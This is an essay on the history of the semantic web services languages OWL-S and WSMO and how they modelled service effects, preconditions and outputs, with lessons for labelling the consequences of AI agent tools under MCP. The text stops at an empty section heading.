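# Machine-readable effects in semantic web services, and what they predict for labeling agent tools

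## Web services and the plan to let software combine them

Semantic web services were a research program of the 2000s that aimed to let software find services on the internet and combine them without a programmer writing the connections. A web service is a program that other programs call over a network through a published interface, such as an airline's booking system that travel sites query. Researchers proposed that organizations publish a formal description of each service they offered, covering what it needs, what it returns and what it changes in the world. They designed several languages for these descriptions. The best known were OWL-S and WSMO, and most of the work on both ended around 2008.

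*OWL-S* (Martin, Burstein and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of making all the travel arrangements for a conference. At the time, the user had to choose the services, work out by hand how they fitted together, and make sure someone wrote custom software wherever two services had to share information. Martin and colleagues wanted a program to do all of this from a high-level statement of the goal. Such a program would regularly encounter services it had not been written to use, and would have to learn about them from their descriptions.

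### What a program can learn from a WSDL file

The Web Services Description Language (WSDL) is a language for describing a web service's operations and message formats. It comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web. W3C's *Web Services Description Language (WSDL) Version 2.0 Part 0* (2007) uses a fictional hotel's reservation service as its worked example. The service offers two operations. CheckAvailability takes a check-in date, a check-out date and a room type, and returns a room rate. MakeReservation takes a name, an address and credit card details, and returns a confirmation number.

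The WSDL file for CheckAvailability is about a page of XML, a text format that encloses each piece of data in labeled tags. Its "types" part defines a request message with two dates and the room type as text, a reply message with one decimal number, and an error message. The "interface" part ties these messages to an operation, so the client (the software that calls the service) can expect either a reply or an error after each request. The "binding" part specifies the transmission protocol, and the "service" part gives the network address.

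A program can use this file to build a correct request and check that the reply has the right form. The reply is just a number. The editors explain in the prose around the example that it is a price in US dollars and that zero means the hotel has no such room, but the file's definitions include neither fact. A program relying on the file alone could therefore read zero to mean that the room costs nothing.

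The editors leave MakeReservation, the harder case, out of their first file to keep the example simple. By the same pattern, its entry would list a request with a name, an address and card details, and a reply with a confirmation number. The entry would not show that the call spends money, when the hotel charges the card, or that one fewer room is then available to others. A programmer guesses all this from the word "reservation" and from having booked hotels before. A program that works only from message formats can detect only that text goes out and a number comes back, much as with CheckAvailability.

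WSDL 2.0 does have one way to describe consequences. A file's author can mark an operation as safe, which means that calling it doesn't commit the client to anything, such as a purchase. The editors mark CheckAvailability this way. But the mark is only yes-or-no, so when it is missing, the client still can't learn from the file what the operation costs or changes.

These omissions were deliberate. W3C calls a WSDL document "inherently only a partial description of a service" and leaves the rest, including what the messages mean and the order in which a client should invoke the operations, to documentation for human readers. *Web Service Semantics* (Akkiraju, Farrell and colleagues, 2005), by a group from IBM and the University of Georgia, more bluntly criticizes WSDL for working at the level of syntax and being unable to express what a service requires or can do.

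W3C's *Web Services Architecture* (2004) gives the fullest account of the gap. It separates two agreements between the service's provider and the client's owner. One covers how messages are exchanged, and WSDL describes it. The other covers the purpose and consequences of the exchange, and may be a legal contract or an informal, oral or implicit agreement. The editors expected that richer languages would bring more of this second agreement into the machine-readable description, allowing people to automate more of the work. Semantic web services were an attempt to do this.

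### Registries, ontologies, RDF and OWL

A program has to find a service before it can read its description. Providers therefore listed their services in searchable catalogs called registries. The main specification for registries was Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI), which *OWL-S' Relationship to Selected Other Technologies* (Ankolekar, Martin and colleagues, 2004) compares to a telephone directory. Each business had an entry with its contact details, its services listed by category, and the technical information a client needed to access them. Clients could search by keyword and predefined category. Many fields were optional, including most of those a program would need to match or combine services. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran public UDDI registries, which all seem to have closed before 2010, according to *On the Historic Roots of Agentic AI in Semantic Web Services*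 (Polleres, Bauer and colleagues, 2026).

Keyword search works only when the client and the provider happen to choose the same word. A client that searches for "lodging" will miss a hotel whose owner filed it under "accommodation". One remedy is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines classes of things and the relations between them. *Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO)* (de Bruijn, Bussler and colleagues, 2005) stresses that a community of users must agree on the terminology, and that an ontology generally includes axioms, which are logical statements about its terms. A travel ontology might contain the axiom that every hotel is a kind of lodging.

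RDF, the Resource Description Framework, is W3C's general format for expressing data on the web. Each RDF statement consists of a subject, a property and a value, such as "GreatH", "is located on" and "the island". Web addresses serve as names for the things and the properties, so two publishers can refer to the same hotel without coordinating.

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, became a W3C standard in February 2004. Its users can define classes and relations in far more detail than RDF permits. Because every OWL construct has a precise logical meaning, a program can derive statements that nobody wrote down. If one publisher states that GreatH is a hotel and another states that all hotels are lodgings, the program can conclude that GreatH is a lodging, so a search for lodgings will find it. Ankolekar and colleagues point out that OWL has no special vocabulary for services. Anyone who wanted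 to describe a service had to find a suitable ontology or build one. OWL-S is a set of OWL ontologies that provides this vocabulary.

### Services as planning operators

A shared vocabulary helps a program recognize a hotel. It does not help the program work out that the hotel booking depends on the flight, or that both cost money. Here the researchers drew on automated planning, a branch of AI much older than the web. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It holds the state of the world as a set of facts and treats each available action as an operator. An operator has preconditions, which must hold before the action can take place, and effects, which are the facts that the action makes true or false. An operator for booking a hotel room might look like this:

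- Preconditions: the traveler arrives on May 3; room 12 is free that night.
- Effects: the traveler has room 12 and the card carries a charge (now true); room 12 is free that night (now false).

To apply the operator, the planner checks that its current facts include both preconditions. It then adds the facts the operator makes true, deletes the one it makes false, and leaves the rest unchanged. The planner can also search backward from a goal. If the goal is that the traveler has a room, the planner picks an operator with that effect and takes the operator's preconditions as new goals. One of these is that the traveler arrives on May 3, so the planner finds an operator with that effect, in this case booking a flight, and puts the flight before the hotel. This style of operator goes back to STRIPS, a planner that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI International) built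 around 1970.

The central technical idea was to describe a web service in the same form as an operator, so that a planner could treat a call to the service as one more action. Martin and colleagues give the example of a service that sells something. Its precondition is a valid credit card, its inputs are the card number and expiration date, its output is a receipt, and its effect is a charge on the card. The receipt is only a message, while the charge changes the buyer's finances whether or not any program reads the receipt. Output and effect are easy to confuse because they usually arrive at the same time.

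Inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects are abbreviated as IOPE. A WSDL file describes the format of the inputs and outputs. OWL-S and WSMO had to add the preconditions and effects. A planner needs these for the conference trip, because it cannot arrange the bookings in a sensible order or keep within a budget unless the descriptions include what each booking requires and changes.

### From the 2001 vision to the last releases

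The Semantic Web's public starting point was a 2001 article in *Scientific American* by Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila. They proposed a web whose content programs could interpret as well as display, and software agents were central to the idea. In a passage that Polleres and colleagues quote in their talk slides, an agent finds medical care for somebody's mother, calling a service run by another organization at each step. It retrieves the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent, looks up lists of providers, and keeps those that are covered by her insurance, within 20 miles of her home, and rated highly by services the family trusts.

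Work on a language for describing such services began in early 2001. It was first called DAML-S, after the DARPA Agent Markup Language program, through which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded many of its authors. DAML-S was built on an ontology language that came before OWL, according to Cover Pages (2004), a news site on XML standards. When OWL replaced that language, DAML-S became OWL-S. Lassila co-wrote OWL-S, and Hendler was one of the DARPA program's managers.

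Money also came from Europe. Researchers from universities and industry founded the Semantic Web Services Initiative in the autumn of 2002, and many of them were working on projects with DARPA, European Union or national funding, according to the group's *A Semantic Web Services Architecture*. WSMO was the main European effort. De Bruijn and colleagues credit the European Commission with funding it through seven projects, and also list support from Science Foundation Ireland and an Austrian technology program.

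Nine W3C members, including Nokia, France Telecom, Toshiba and Stanford University, submitted OWL-S to the consortium in November 2004. In the submission letter, W3C's *OWL Web Ontology Language for Services (OWL-S)*, they proposed that W3C use OWL-S as input for a new working group on semantic web services. Each member expected to be able to send one person to such a group, but none would commit to it. Research institutes in Innsbruck and Galway, together with BT, the Open University and SAP, submitted WSMO in June 2005.

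Three years later the effort was largely over. Polleres and colleagues say that work on both languages ended around 2008, when the last releases and project deliverables appeared, and that the field remained largely academic. Axel Polleres was one of the three editors of WSMO, so this unflattering account of the project comes from a participant.

### What a Member Submission is

Both languages appear on W3C's website as "Member Submissions", which are documents that W3C publishes at the request of one or more of its members. Under the rules in a draft of its process document, W3C acknowledges or rejects each request, and an acknowledgment only records publicly that the request was made. The notice at the front of OWL-S states that publication implies neither endorsement of the content nor a commitment by W3C to spend resources on the subject.

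A "W3C standard" usually means a W3C "Recommendation". A working group drafts it and builds consensus around it, W3C members and software developers review it, and W3C's director endorses it. WSDL 2.0 became a Recommendation in June 2007, and its working group also released a set of tests and a report on existing implementations. A submission comes earlier, as one way for members to show interest in a topic before W3C decides to work on it (W3C, 2003).

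W3C staff also comment on submissions. In W3C's *Team Comment on Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO) Submission* (2005), Carine Bournez asked for real use cases and found little justification for the technical choices. She also wrote that WSMO's designers had worked in isolation from W3C's own standards, since WSMO did not build on RDF or OWL and had no connection to WSDL. OWL-S's designers had linked their language to WSDL partly because industry was already adopting work like WSDL, but the WSMO submission did not explain how a provider could connect an existing WSDL file to WSMO.

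### The same problem with AI agents

Programs that choose which services to call are now in everyday use. In an AI agent, a language model decides the next step and acts by calling tools, which are functions or remote services that might search a mailbox, query a database or delete a file. Many agents connect to their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Polleres and colleagues liken MCP's tool descriptions to those of the older web services, because both specify the input format precisely but describe what the tool or service does in ordinary language, which can be misread. The software running an agent must decide which calls can proceed immediately and which need a person's approval. A short machine-readable label stating a tool's consequences, such as that it only reads data or that it can destroy data, would make that decision easier, and MCP already has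 a few such labels. Few providers ever supplied the descriptions that OWL-S and WSMO were built to hold, so it is reasonable to ask whether tool providers will supply these labels and make them accurate enough to rely on.

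## How OWL-S describes what a service changes

OWL-S distinguishes a service's outputs, the information it returns, from its effects, the changes it makes in the world. In June 2004, Drew McDermott of Yale University, one of the language's designers, circulated a draft chapter, *Modeling Services as Processes*, that states the distinction concisely: "Effects describe conditions in the world, while outputs describe information."

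In one example in the draft, a program orders 1,000 bolts through a supplier's web service. One effect is that the buyer now owns the bolts. If the supplier also sends an order number, that number is an output. A service that only looks up the price of bolts has an output but no effect.

### Receipts and knowledge

The rule is not always as easy to apply as in the bolts example. In 2003, when OWL-S was still called DAML-S, its designers and early users argued over several awkward cases on W3C's public mailing lists.

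Monika Solanki of De Montfort University wondered whether DAML-S could drop effects, since they seemed to show up in the output anyway. Sheila McIlraith, a DAML-S designer then at Stanford, disagreed in a message that Michael Kifer (2003) quotes. For a bookseller's service, she wrote, the output is the purchase receipt, and the effect is that the seller sends the book if it is in stock. A program that combines services must account for the shipment, just as a person would. If the network loses the receipt, the book is still on its way, and resending the receipt does not send another book.

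Other participants defined "effect" differently. In a proposal that McIlraith (2003) quotes, Walden Mathews defined the effect of a card payment as the existence of a new transaction identifier. He called the customer's higher loan balance and lower available credit "post-conditions". Under the OWL-S rule, the changes in balance and credit are effects. The identifier is harder to classify, because the bank's new record of the transaction is a change in the world, while the number the customer receives is information about that record. Jeff Lansing (2003) counted the two changed amounts as effects and used "post-condition" only for the statement that each had changed by exactly the transaction amount. In another payment example, Kifer was willing to call the output itself, an "Approved" or "Rejected" message, the effect. McIlraith replied to Mathews that computer scientists used these terms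 inconsistently, and that his distinction, though perhaps reasonable, did not match how DAML-S used "effect".

When a client learns something from a service, that also looks like a change, though only in the client. Solanki asked whether learning a book's ISBN could be an effect. McIlraith (2003) answered that it could, but that the modeler should write it as an output. A client must already know an ISBN to supply it as input, so the input amounts to a "knowledge precondition". An output such as a price amounts to a "knowledge effect", because the client knows the price afterwards. Narayanan and McIlraith (2002) had used the same correspondence to translate DAML-S into the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions and change.

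Mithun Sheshagiri of Hewlett-Packard pointed out that DAML-S accepted anything as an effect. A modeler could write Knows(ISBN) as an effect, and a program could match it to the precondition of another service. McIlraith (2003) warned that one could just as easily write Foobar(ISBN). The word "Knows" means nothing to a program until somebody defines how knowledge behaves in the logic. In April 2004 McDermott still listed a client's new knowledge among the effects that were an open problem to represent.

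McIlraith also assumed that a client knows all the effects of a process it invokes. This holds only if the description is accurate and the client can tell which of several possible effects occurred. The designers revisited the second condition in 2004.

### Effects and postconditions

Kifer, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, insisted on distinguishing effects from postconditions. In his terms, an effect is what an action does, and a postcondition is a constraint that must hold afterwards. If the constraint fails, the system should abort the action and undo its effects. For a card payment, the effect might be that the balance rises by $30, and the postcondition that the balance stays within the limit. David Martin, the editor of OWL-S, considered the words synonyms. McDermott had never heard anyone use "postcondition" in Kifer's way, but Kifer (2003) noted that he and McDermott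 agreed on the main point, that an action imposes its effects on the world, while a program only checks whether a condition holds.

Steve Battle of Hewlett-Packard suggested another definition in April 2004, in which an effect is true because of an action and a postcondition is true after it. If a shopper puts item A in a trolley and then adds item B, the effect of the second action is that B is in the trolley. That A is still there is only a postcondition, because the second action did not put it there. Kifer (2004) saw little use in writing down postconditions of this kind, since a reasoning system could derive them from the rule that an action leaves everything else unchanged. Martin then asked how to state that the output of an interest calculation service is the daily compounded interest on the input balance. Kifer preferred to call this an effect as well. By the draft's rule it isn't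 one, because it describes how the output depends on the input, and the calculation changes nothing in the world.

OWL-S ended up with effects and no separate postconditions. McDermott's point that effects are "imposed" matters for how a program reads them, because an effect formula looks like a statement of fact but works as an instruction for updating a set of facts. In messages of November 2003 and April 2004, McDermott explained the main forms:

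- A plain fact, such as "I own the Mona Lisa", means that the program should add this fact to its picture of the world.
- (not p) means that the program should delete p.
- (when p q) means that if p was true before the action, q becomes true after it.
- (increase f a) means that the quantity f goes up by the amount a.
- (new x p) means that a new thing x comes into existence and has the property p.

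The last form was not standard in planning, but several people with practical planning applications had told McDermott they needed it. A purchase order, for example, does not exist until somebody places it.

On the list, Charlie Abela doubted that a service developer would take the trouble to identify all these conditions and effects.

### Profile, process model and grounding

An OWL-S description has three parts. The profile is an advertisement that a registry compares with what clients are looking for. It contains the provider's contact details, a category, and a summary of the inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. The process model specifies how a client interacts with the service and what happens under which conditions. The grounding connects the process model to actual messages, usually by mapping its inputs and outputs to parts of a WSDL file.

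For the hotel in W3C's WSDL example, the profile would advertise that the service books rooms in return for payment. The process model would list the name, address and card details as inputs, the confirmation number as output, and the charge and the reservation as effects. The grounding would specify which field of the request message carries the card number. A client needs the profile only to choose the service. After that, as Martin and colleagues put it, "the Profile is useless", and the client works from the process model and the grounding.

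The profile and the process model can therefore both contain effects. Martin and colleagues hoped that the profile would repeat a subset of what the process model contained, but OWL-S does not enforce this. In their extreme example, which is still valid OWL-S, a service advertises itself as a travel agent but has the process model of a bookseller. When a client selects it to book a trip, the service asks for a book title and an ISBN. Providers can also deliberately leave some of a service's functions out of the profile.

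The process model treats each service as one or more processes. In an atomic process, the client sends one message and the service responds in a single step. A composite process combines several steps, such as searching for a book and then paying for it. It describes what the client can do by sending and receiving a series of messages, not a program that the service runs, so the client gets the overall effect only if it carries out the whole series. Effects belong primarily to the individual steps, and OWL-S describes them with a construct called a Result.

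### The parts of a Result

Up to version 1.0, OWL-S had separate conditional outputs and conditional effects, each with its own condition. Release 1.1 replaced both with the Result, which holds an output and an effect under one shared condition. Burstein (2004), in *Update on OWL-S Process Model for Release 1.1*, described Results as "bundled". According to DAML's *OWL-S Release Status*, the designers deprecated the old property for effects in both the process model and the profile.

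The draft uses the example of a purchase to justify the bundle. If the purchase succeeds, ownership transfers to the buyer, who gets a confirmation number. If it fails, the buyer gets a failure message and nothing else changes. A Result directly records that the confirmation number goes with the change of ownership. If outputs and effects were listed separately, a program would have to compare their conditions to work that out.

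A Result has four properties:

- *inCondition* is the condition under which this Result occurs, and not another.
- *resultVar* declares result variables, which are placeholders for values that the condition refers to, such as a card's current limit. The same Result can use these values again in its output and effect.
- *withOutput* describes the output in this case. It can also express how the output depends on the inputs, so it suits Martin's interest calculation.
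- *hasEffect* contains the formula for the change.

In OWL-S, a process must declare every output by name, but effects have no names and appear only inside Results. According to a message headed *A bunch of OWL-S difficulties*, this difference was deliberate, and Results are optional. A provider could therefore publish a valid process model that declares all its inputs and outputs but no effects.

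### A card with a $50 limit

The draft's worked example is a service that charges a credit card. The original takes more than 60 lines of XML, with the conditions and effects in a logical notation. In plain words, it contains the following:

- **Inputs:** the object purchased, the purchase amount, and the card.
- **Output:** a confirmation number.
- **Result 1**
  - *resultVar:* H, an amount in dollars.
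  - *inCondition:* the card's credit limit is currently H, and H is at least the purchase amount.
  - *withOutput:* a confirmation number.
  - *hasEffect:* the number confirms the purchase, the buyer owns the object, and the credit limit falls by the purchase amount.
- **Result 2**
  - *resultVar:* L, an amount in dollars.
  - *inCondition:* the card's credit limit is currently L, and L is less than the purchase amount.
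  - *withOutput:* 00000000.
  - *hasEffect:* none.

H and L stand for the same quantity. The example needs two variables because a result variable is valid only within its own Result.

Suppose the card has a limit of $50 and the client wants to buy something for $30. H takes the value 50, and since 50 is at least 30, Result 1 applies. The client receives a confirmation number, the buyer owns the object, and the limit falls from $50 to $20. If the client tries to spend $80 instead, L takes the value 50, which is less than 80, so Result 2 applies. The client receives 00000000, and the limit stays at $50.

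The effect of one call can also determine which Result applies to the next. After the $30 purchase, a second $30 purchase would fail because the limit is now only $20. A planner that had only the outputs would have no basis for predicting this failure.

The example's flaws show how much depends on the vocabulary. A bank would normally say that a purchase reduces the available credit, not the credit limit. Mathews had noted in 2003 that the current balance plus the available credit always equals the limit. A client that used "credit limit" in the bank's sense would wrongly conclude that the bank had cut the customer's limit to $20. The effect formula also states that somebody owns the object but does not identify the owner.

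Burstein's slides contain a similar example of a client buying a book. This one does name the new owner, and it has three Results: a confirmed sale, a book that is out of stock, and a card with insufficient funds. But the sale is confirmed only if the price is greater than the card's balance, and a lower price produces the message about insufficient funds. If "balance" means the money available, the test is backwards. A human reader would probably see what Burstein meant, but a planner would apply the formula as written and predict a sale only when the card had too little money to cover the price.

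### Predicting an effect or inferring it afterwards

In the card example, a client that knows the limit is $50 can predict before the call that an $80 purchase will fail. A client that doesn't know the limit can make the call, receive 00000000, and conclude that the limit was below $80 and that nothing changed.

Participants had already disagreed about reasoning backward from an output. In August 2003 Sheshagiri (2003) described a loan service that returns "loan approved" if the customer's credit rating is good and "loan denied" if it is poor. He asked whether a client that receives "loan denied" may infer that the rating is poor, which would help it decide what to try next. Solanki thought not, partly because a lender may not want to reveal its reasons. Sheshagiri replied that a lender who puts the condition in a public description evidently wants customers to know it. Even if a poor rating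 leads to a denial, there may be denials for other reasons, so the inference works only if the output appears in exactly the stated circumstances. In October McDermott confirmed that DAML-S uses this stronger meaning, in which the client gets the output "if and only if" the condition is true.

The question came up again when the designers asked for comments on the June draft. Joachim Peer (2004) wrote that a client could interpret a Result in at least two ways. Before the call, it could infer from a true inCondition that the effect and output will follow. After the call, it could infer from the output that the effect has occurred, and therefore that the condition was true when the call was made. Peer thought the difference might not matter for the credit card, since the client and the service may both be able to check the limit. He gave a lottery as a hard case, because no client can know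 in advance whether the condition for winning holds.

Burstein and McDermott replied with different answers. Burstein (2004) had intended something close to the after-the-call interpretation, except that the condition would be true at the end of the service's run. McDermott (2004) held that there was only one interpretation, in which a true condition leads to the effect and the output, and that Peer had described two uses of it. One use is deduction, which predicts from the condition, and the other is abduction, which infers the condition that would explain the observed output.

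McDermott's answer fits the card example better. After the $30 purchase succeeds, the limit is $20, so the condition that the limit is at least $30 is no longer true. Under Burstein's version, the client would wrongly conclude from the confirmation number that the remaining limit is at least $30. This mistake arises whenever the effect changes the quantity that the condition tests.

Peer concluded that people who write descriptions need to give each effect a distinguishable output, because otherwise a client can't infer afterwards which effect occurred. If a service returned the same "request received" message for a successful and a failed payment, the client could still predict the outcome if it knew the limit, but it couldn't learn the outcome from the reply. The card example meets this requirement only if the provider makes sure that no real confirmation number is 00000000, the value returned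 on failure. Result 1 specifies only a confirmation number in text form, which doesn't exclude eight zeros.

The card is a harder case than Peer allowed, because a client often has a card number but cannot read the limit. Before an $80 purchase, such a client can predict only that either the buyer will get the object and the limit will fall by $80, or nothing will change. That is enough to decide whether to ask the cardholder for permission, since a charge is possible, but not enough to plan later steps that require the object. The client would have to make the call and read the output before choosing the next step. If the reply never arrives, the client must find out some other way whether the charge went through.

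### When a precondition is false

A precondition belongs to the whole process, while an inCondition belongs to one Result. If an inCondition is false, that Result does not occur, and the description can contain another Result that covers the case. If a precondition is false, the draft leaves the consequences of the call "undefined", so the client can't assume that the call will fail or that a failure will be harmless.

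Where a condition is placed therefore determines what a client can know. In the card example, the sufficient limit is an inCondition, so the client can rely on an $80 purchase changing nothing. The submitted version of OWL-S also has a bookseller whose precondition is that the card exists and is not overdrawn. If the card service likewise treated a sufficient limit as a precondition, its description would cover only the $30 purchase. The bank might reject the $80 purchase, or accept it and add a fee, and the client could not tell which from the description.

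In an exchange about a book-buying process that required a valid card, McDermott read a precondition as a statement about the world and rejected the view that it is simply a test that some program runs. If the statement is false, the consequences are undefined, whether or not the client knows this.

The wording on preconditions changed before the overview reached W3C. The credit-card example and the word "undefined" come from the June draft. Martin (2004) reported that by July the draft had become part of the overview for release 1.1, with "some further refinements". The draft includes the sentence "A process cannot be invoked unless its preconditions are true", which is hard to reconcile with "undefined", since a call that nobody can make has no consequences. A beta version of the overview by Martin and colleagues kept this sentence. In the version that reached W3C in November, a process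 "will not execute properly" unless its preconditions are true. This is closer to McDermott's reading, because it means that a client can make the call anyway and that something may go wrong.

### Why the formulas were stored as text

OWL itself could not express the conditions and effects in an OWL-S description. An OWL file consists of RDF statements, and a program that reads an RDF statement treats it as a fact. If a bookseller wrote "the client owns the book" as an RDF statement, the program would treat it as true now, before any purchase. RDF also has no suitable variables. A formula about "the card" must refer to whichever card the client supplies in a given call, but a name in RDF refers to the same thing everywhere. And an effect such as "the limit falls by the purchase amount" compares the state before the call with the state after it, so it isn't a fact about either state alone.

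The designers solved this by storing each formula as a literal, a piece of text that RDF software carries without interpreting. The provider labels each formula with its language. Among the languages Martin and colleagues mention are KIF (Knowledge Interchange Format), a general notation for logic, and PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a notation for planning problems. Formulas in these two are plain strings. SWRL, which adds rules to OWL, and DRS, another notation for logical formulas, have XML encodings, so their formulas are XML literals.

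Storing formulas this way also kept OWL-S within OWL DL, a restricted form of OWL designed so that a reasoner always finishes. Burstein listed compliance with OWL DL among the changes for release 1.1. McDermott had suggested in April 2004 that an XML literal could "hide" the parts of an effect that OWL DL did not allow.

An ordinary OWL reasoner ignored the formulas for conditions and effects. It could infer that a service returning a hotel reservation also returns a lodging reservation, because the types of inputs and outputs refer to OWL classes, but it could not infer that two services both charge a card or find every service that does. It also could not distinguish a condition from an effect by its formula. OWL-S has separate classes for the two, but its designers conceded that they had no way to declare the difference and that the classes were there for human readers.

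Martin and colleagues still considered the arrangement workable. An OWL-S program would extract the text, replace the variables with the values for the current call, and treat the result as ordinary RDF. They called this "field engineering" and thought it was usually not too difficult. They admitted that a wide choice of languages is usually a bad idea for such a crucial job, but argued that the differences here were mostly superficial and that translating between the notations was fairly easy.

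Their argument is sound for a single program whose developers control both the client and the services. It is weaker for the open web that OWL-S was meant for, where a client calls services it has never used before. The client needs a parser for whichever language the provider chose and software that can reason about changes. A client with only a standard OWL reasoner could find the effects in the file but not use them.

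## How WSMO describes conditions before and after a service runs

OWL-S has one kind of precondition and one kind of effect. WSMO splits each of these in two, depending on whether a condition concerns information or the state of the world. A WSMO postcondition describes the information that exists after the service has run. This differs from the kind of constraint that Michael Kifer, one of WSMO's designers, had proposed on the W3C lists.

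### The four elements

WSMO descriptions consist of ontologies, web services, goals and mediators. The ontologies supply the vocabulary for the rest. A web service description contains one capability, which describes what the service does, and one or more interfaces, which describe how it works. Each interface covers the messages between client and service (the choreography) and the provider's use of other services (the orchestration). In a goal, the client describes what it wants. *Relationship of WSMO to other relevant technologies* (de Bruijn, Fensel and colleagues, 2005) stresses this difference from OWL-S, where clients and providers both fill in a profile.

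Mediators connect elements whose authors used different terms or message patterns. If one travel ontology has "travelers" and another has "passengers", a mediator can translate between them. WSMO has separate mediator types for importing ontologies, linking two goals, linking a web service to a goal, and linking two web services. The designers considered mediators a key element but had not finished specifying them. Arroyo, Cimpian and colleagues (2005) acknowledge in *Web Service Modeling Ontology Primer* that nobody had yet defined how a mediator between two goals would work. In W3C's comment on the submission, Carine Bournez asked which mismatches mediators could resolve, and how.

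### The capability of a ticket service

De Bruijn and colleagues describe four main parts of a capability. Preconditions "specify the information space of the Web service before its execution", and postconditions describe that space afterwards. Assumptions describe the state of the world before execution, and effects describe it afterwards.

Arroyo and colleagues illustrate this with Book Ticket, a fictional service that sells tickets for trips starting in Austria and accepts two invented brands of credit card. The table restates the service's capability in plain words, next to the closest parts of OWL-S.

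| Part of the WSMO capability | Book Ticket | Closest part of OWL-S | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The request names a traveler and a trip that starts in Austria. There is a credit card with balance B. | Inputs, and preconditions about them | Partial |
| Assumption | The card is valid and is a PlasticBuy or a GoldenCard. | Precondition | Close |
| Postcondition | There is a reservation for the traveler, with a ticket for the trip. | Output | Close |
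| Effect | The card's balance is B minus the price of the ticket. | Effect | Close |
| No separate construct | None | Result, which ties an output and an effect to a condition | None |

An OWL-S precondition can correspond to either a precondition or an assumption in WSMO, because OWL-S does not separate conditions on the request from conditions on the world. When a call can end in more than one way, an OWL-S provider can add a second Result, such as one for a rejected card. A WSMO provider has only one capability, so it would have to write the alternatives into that capability's formulas. In the Book Ticket example, the rejection of an invalid card appears only in the choreography, as a rule that produces a negative acknowledgement.

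De Bruijn and colleagues combine the four parts in one formula, in which v₁ to vₙ are the variables that the parts share:

∀v₁,…,vₙ (precondition ∧ assumption → postcondition ∧ effect)

In words, whenever the precondition and the assumption are both true, so are the postcondition and the effect. Suppose the card has a balance of €500 and the ticket costs €120, the price in the primer, so the effect is a balance of €380. A program that reads the formula as an ordinary implication about a single moment would conclude that a card with €500 has €380. A human reader knows from the definitions that the left side describes the time before the call and the right side the time after, but the formula contains no marker of time. McDermott's notation for OWL-S had explicit forms for deleting a fact and increasing a quantity, whereas Book Ticket's effect has no instruction to delete the old balance. A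 participant in Ontolog Forum, an online community for people who work on ontologies, similarly complained that WSMO's documents "don't really specify the semantics of capabilities, preconditions, etc."

The example has another logical flaw. The ticket is a shared variable, so the formula applies to every ticket, but the ticket appears only on the right side. Read literally, the capability means that the service reserves every ticket and charges for each one. The designers obviously meant one suitable ticket.

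### A balance in the provider's database

A bank's service might deduct €120 from a customer's account, where the balance exists only as a number in the bank's database. The one-sentence definitions don't specify what "information space" covers, so the new balance could be a postcondition or an effect. It belongs in the postcondition if the information space covers all the data that the provider stores, but it is an effect if the space covers only what the client and service exchange.

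The slides *Current Efforts towards Semantic Web Services (SWS)* (Polleres, 2005) favor the narrower reading, in which preconditions are conditions on the input and postconditions describe the result in relation to that input. Book Ticket fits this reading only in part. The reduced balance is an effect, but the starting balance appears in the precondition, so the balance is treated as information before the call and as part of the world after it.

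Treating the new balance as an effect is more useful, because the customer has €120 less to spend and a client deciding whether to make the call needs to know this. Polleres's example of an effect is a government service that makes a child a German citizen. An official may do this by adding an entry to a register, but the child's legal rights change too.

Arroyo and colleagues list the reservation in Book Ticket only as a postcondition, although a real booking would give the traveler a right to travel and leave one fewer seat for everyone else. Under the rule in McDermott's draft, those changes would be effects and only the confirmation would be an output. A client that read only Book Ticket's effects would find the charge but not the booking, so it has to read the postconditions as well to learn what the service changes.

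### What a client can check

A precondition is mostly about the client's own request, so the client can check it before sending anything. For a trip from Innsbruck to Venice, the client would use the travel ontology to confirm that the trip starts in Austria. This check fails in the primer. The text describes the ontology's axiom as a necessary and sufficient condition, but the formula contains only the necessary half, that every "trip from Austria" has an origin in Austria. A program therefore cannot conclude that a trip starting in Innsbruck is a "trip from Austria", and the client would have to declare this itself.

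An assumption can depend on facts that the client has no access to. Polleres describes assumptions as conditions that must hold for the service to work correctly, but that are "not necessarily checked/checkable". For example, the primer's ontology counts a credit card as valid if its expiry date has not passed, which any client can check. An unexpired card that the bank has blocked still passes this test, but the payment will probably fail. Only the bank can tell the client whether it will accept the charge.

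WSMO's distinction between information and the world is a poor guide to what a client can check. Book Ticket's assumption, which concerns the world, includes an expiry date printed on the card, while its precondition, which concerns information, includes a balance that the client may be unable to see. The client cannot see the price either, because Arroyo and colleagues expect the provider to keep prices in a private data store. From the description alone, the client can learn that there will be a charge but not how large.

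A capability's formula guarantees the effect only if the precondition and the assumption are both true. If the assumption is false, nothing follows from the formula about the outcome, much as the OWL-S draft called the outcome of a false precondition "undefined". This is likely to happen more often in WSMO, since its designers expected some assumptions to go unchecked. A client that cannot verify an assumption should treat the stated effects as conditional on it, and check after the call what actually happened. A description that lists many assumptions can be formally correct and still give clients little assurance.

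### Matching a goal to a capability

The client writes its goal without reference to any particular service, and a discovery program looks for services whose capabilities satisfy it. In the primer's example, a user wants to travel from Innsbruck to Venice on 15 June 2005. The goal consists of a single postcondition, that there is a reservation with a ticket for a trip from Innsbruck to Venice. It leaves out the date because providers don't usually advertise that they sell tickets only for certain dates.

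The discovery program compares this with Book Ticket's offer, a reservation for any requested trip that starts in Austria. Polleres and colleagues describe such matching as a subsumption test, which checks whether one description covers everything that falls under another. Trips from Austria include trips from Innsbruck to Venice, so the service matches. The match doesn't guarantee a ticket, because a rule in the choreography checks whether the agency has one for that trip only when the client sends its request.

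Even here, a program that applied the formulas exactly would miss the match, because the goal uses the name "item" for the reserved thing, while the capability and the ontology use "reservationItem". Mediators exist to resolve such differences, but the goal and the service import the same ontology, so nobody would think to supply one.

The goal also contains no effect because, as Arroyo and colleagues explain, the user is interested only in the postcondition. The program therefore selects Book Ticket without checking the charge. A client with a budget would have to read the capability's effect after the match or add a condition about money to its goal.

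A goal can have the same four parts as a capability. *Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO) - An Ontology for Semantic Web Services* (Domingue, Roman and Stollberg, 2005) defines them as a capability description "from the requester perspective". The postconditions and effects in a goal are what the client wants to be true after the service runs. A precondition in a goal is ambiguous, because it could be information the client offers to supply or a limit on what the service may ask for. A matching program has to distinguish the two, because a service that demands a passport number fits a client that offers one but not a client that refuses to give one.

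### The WSML languages

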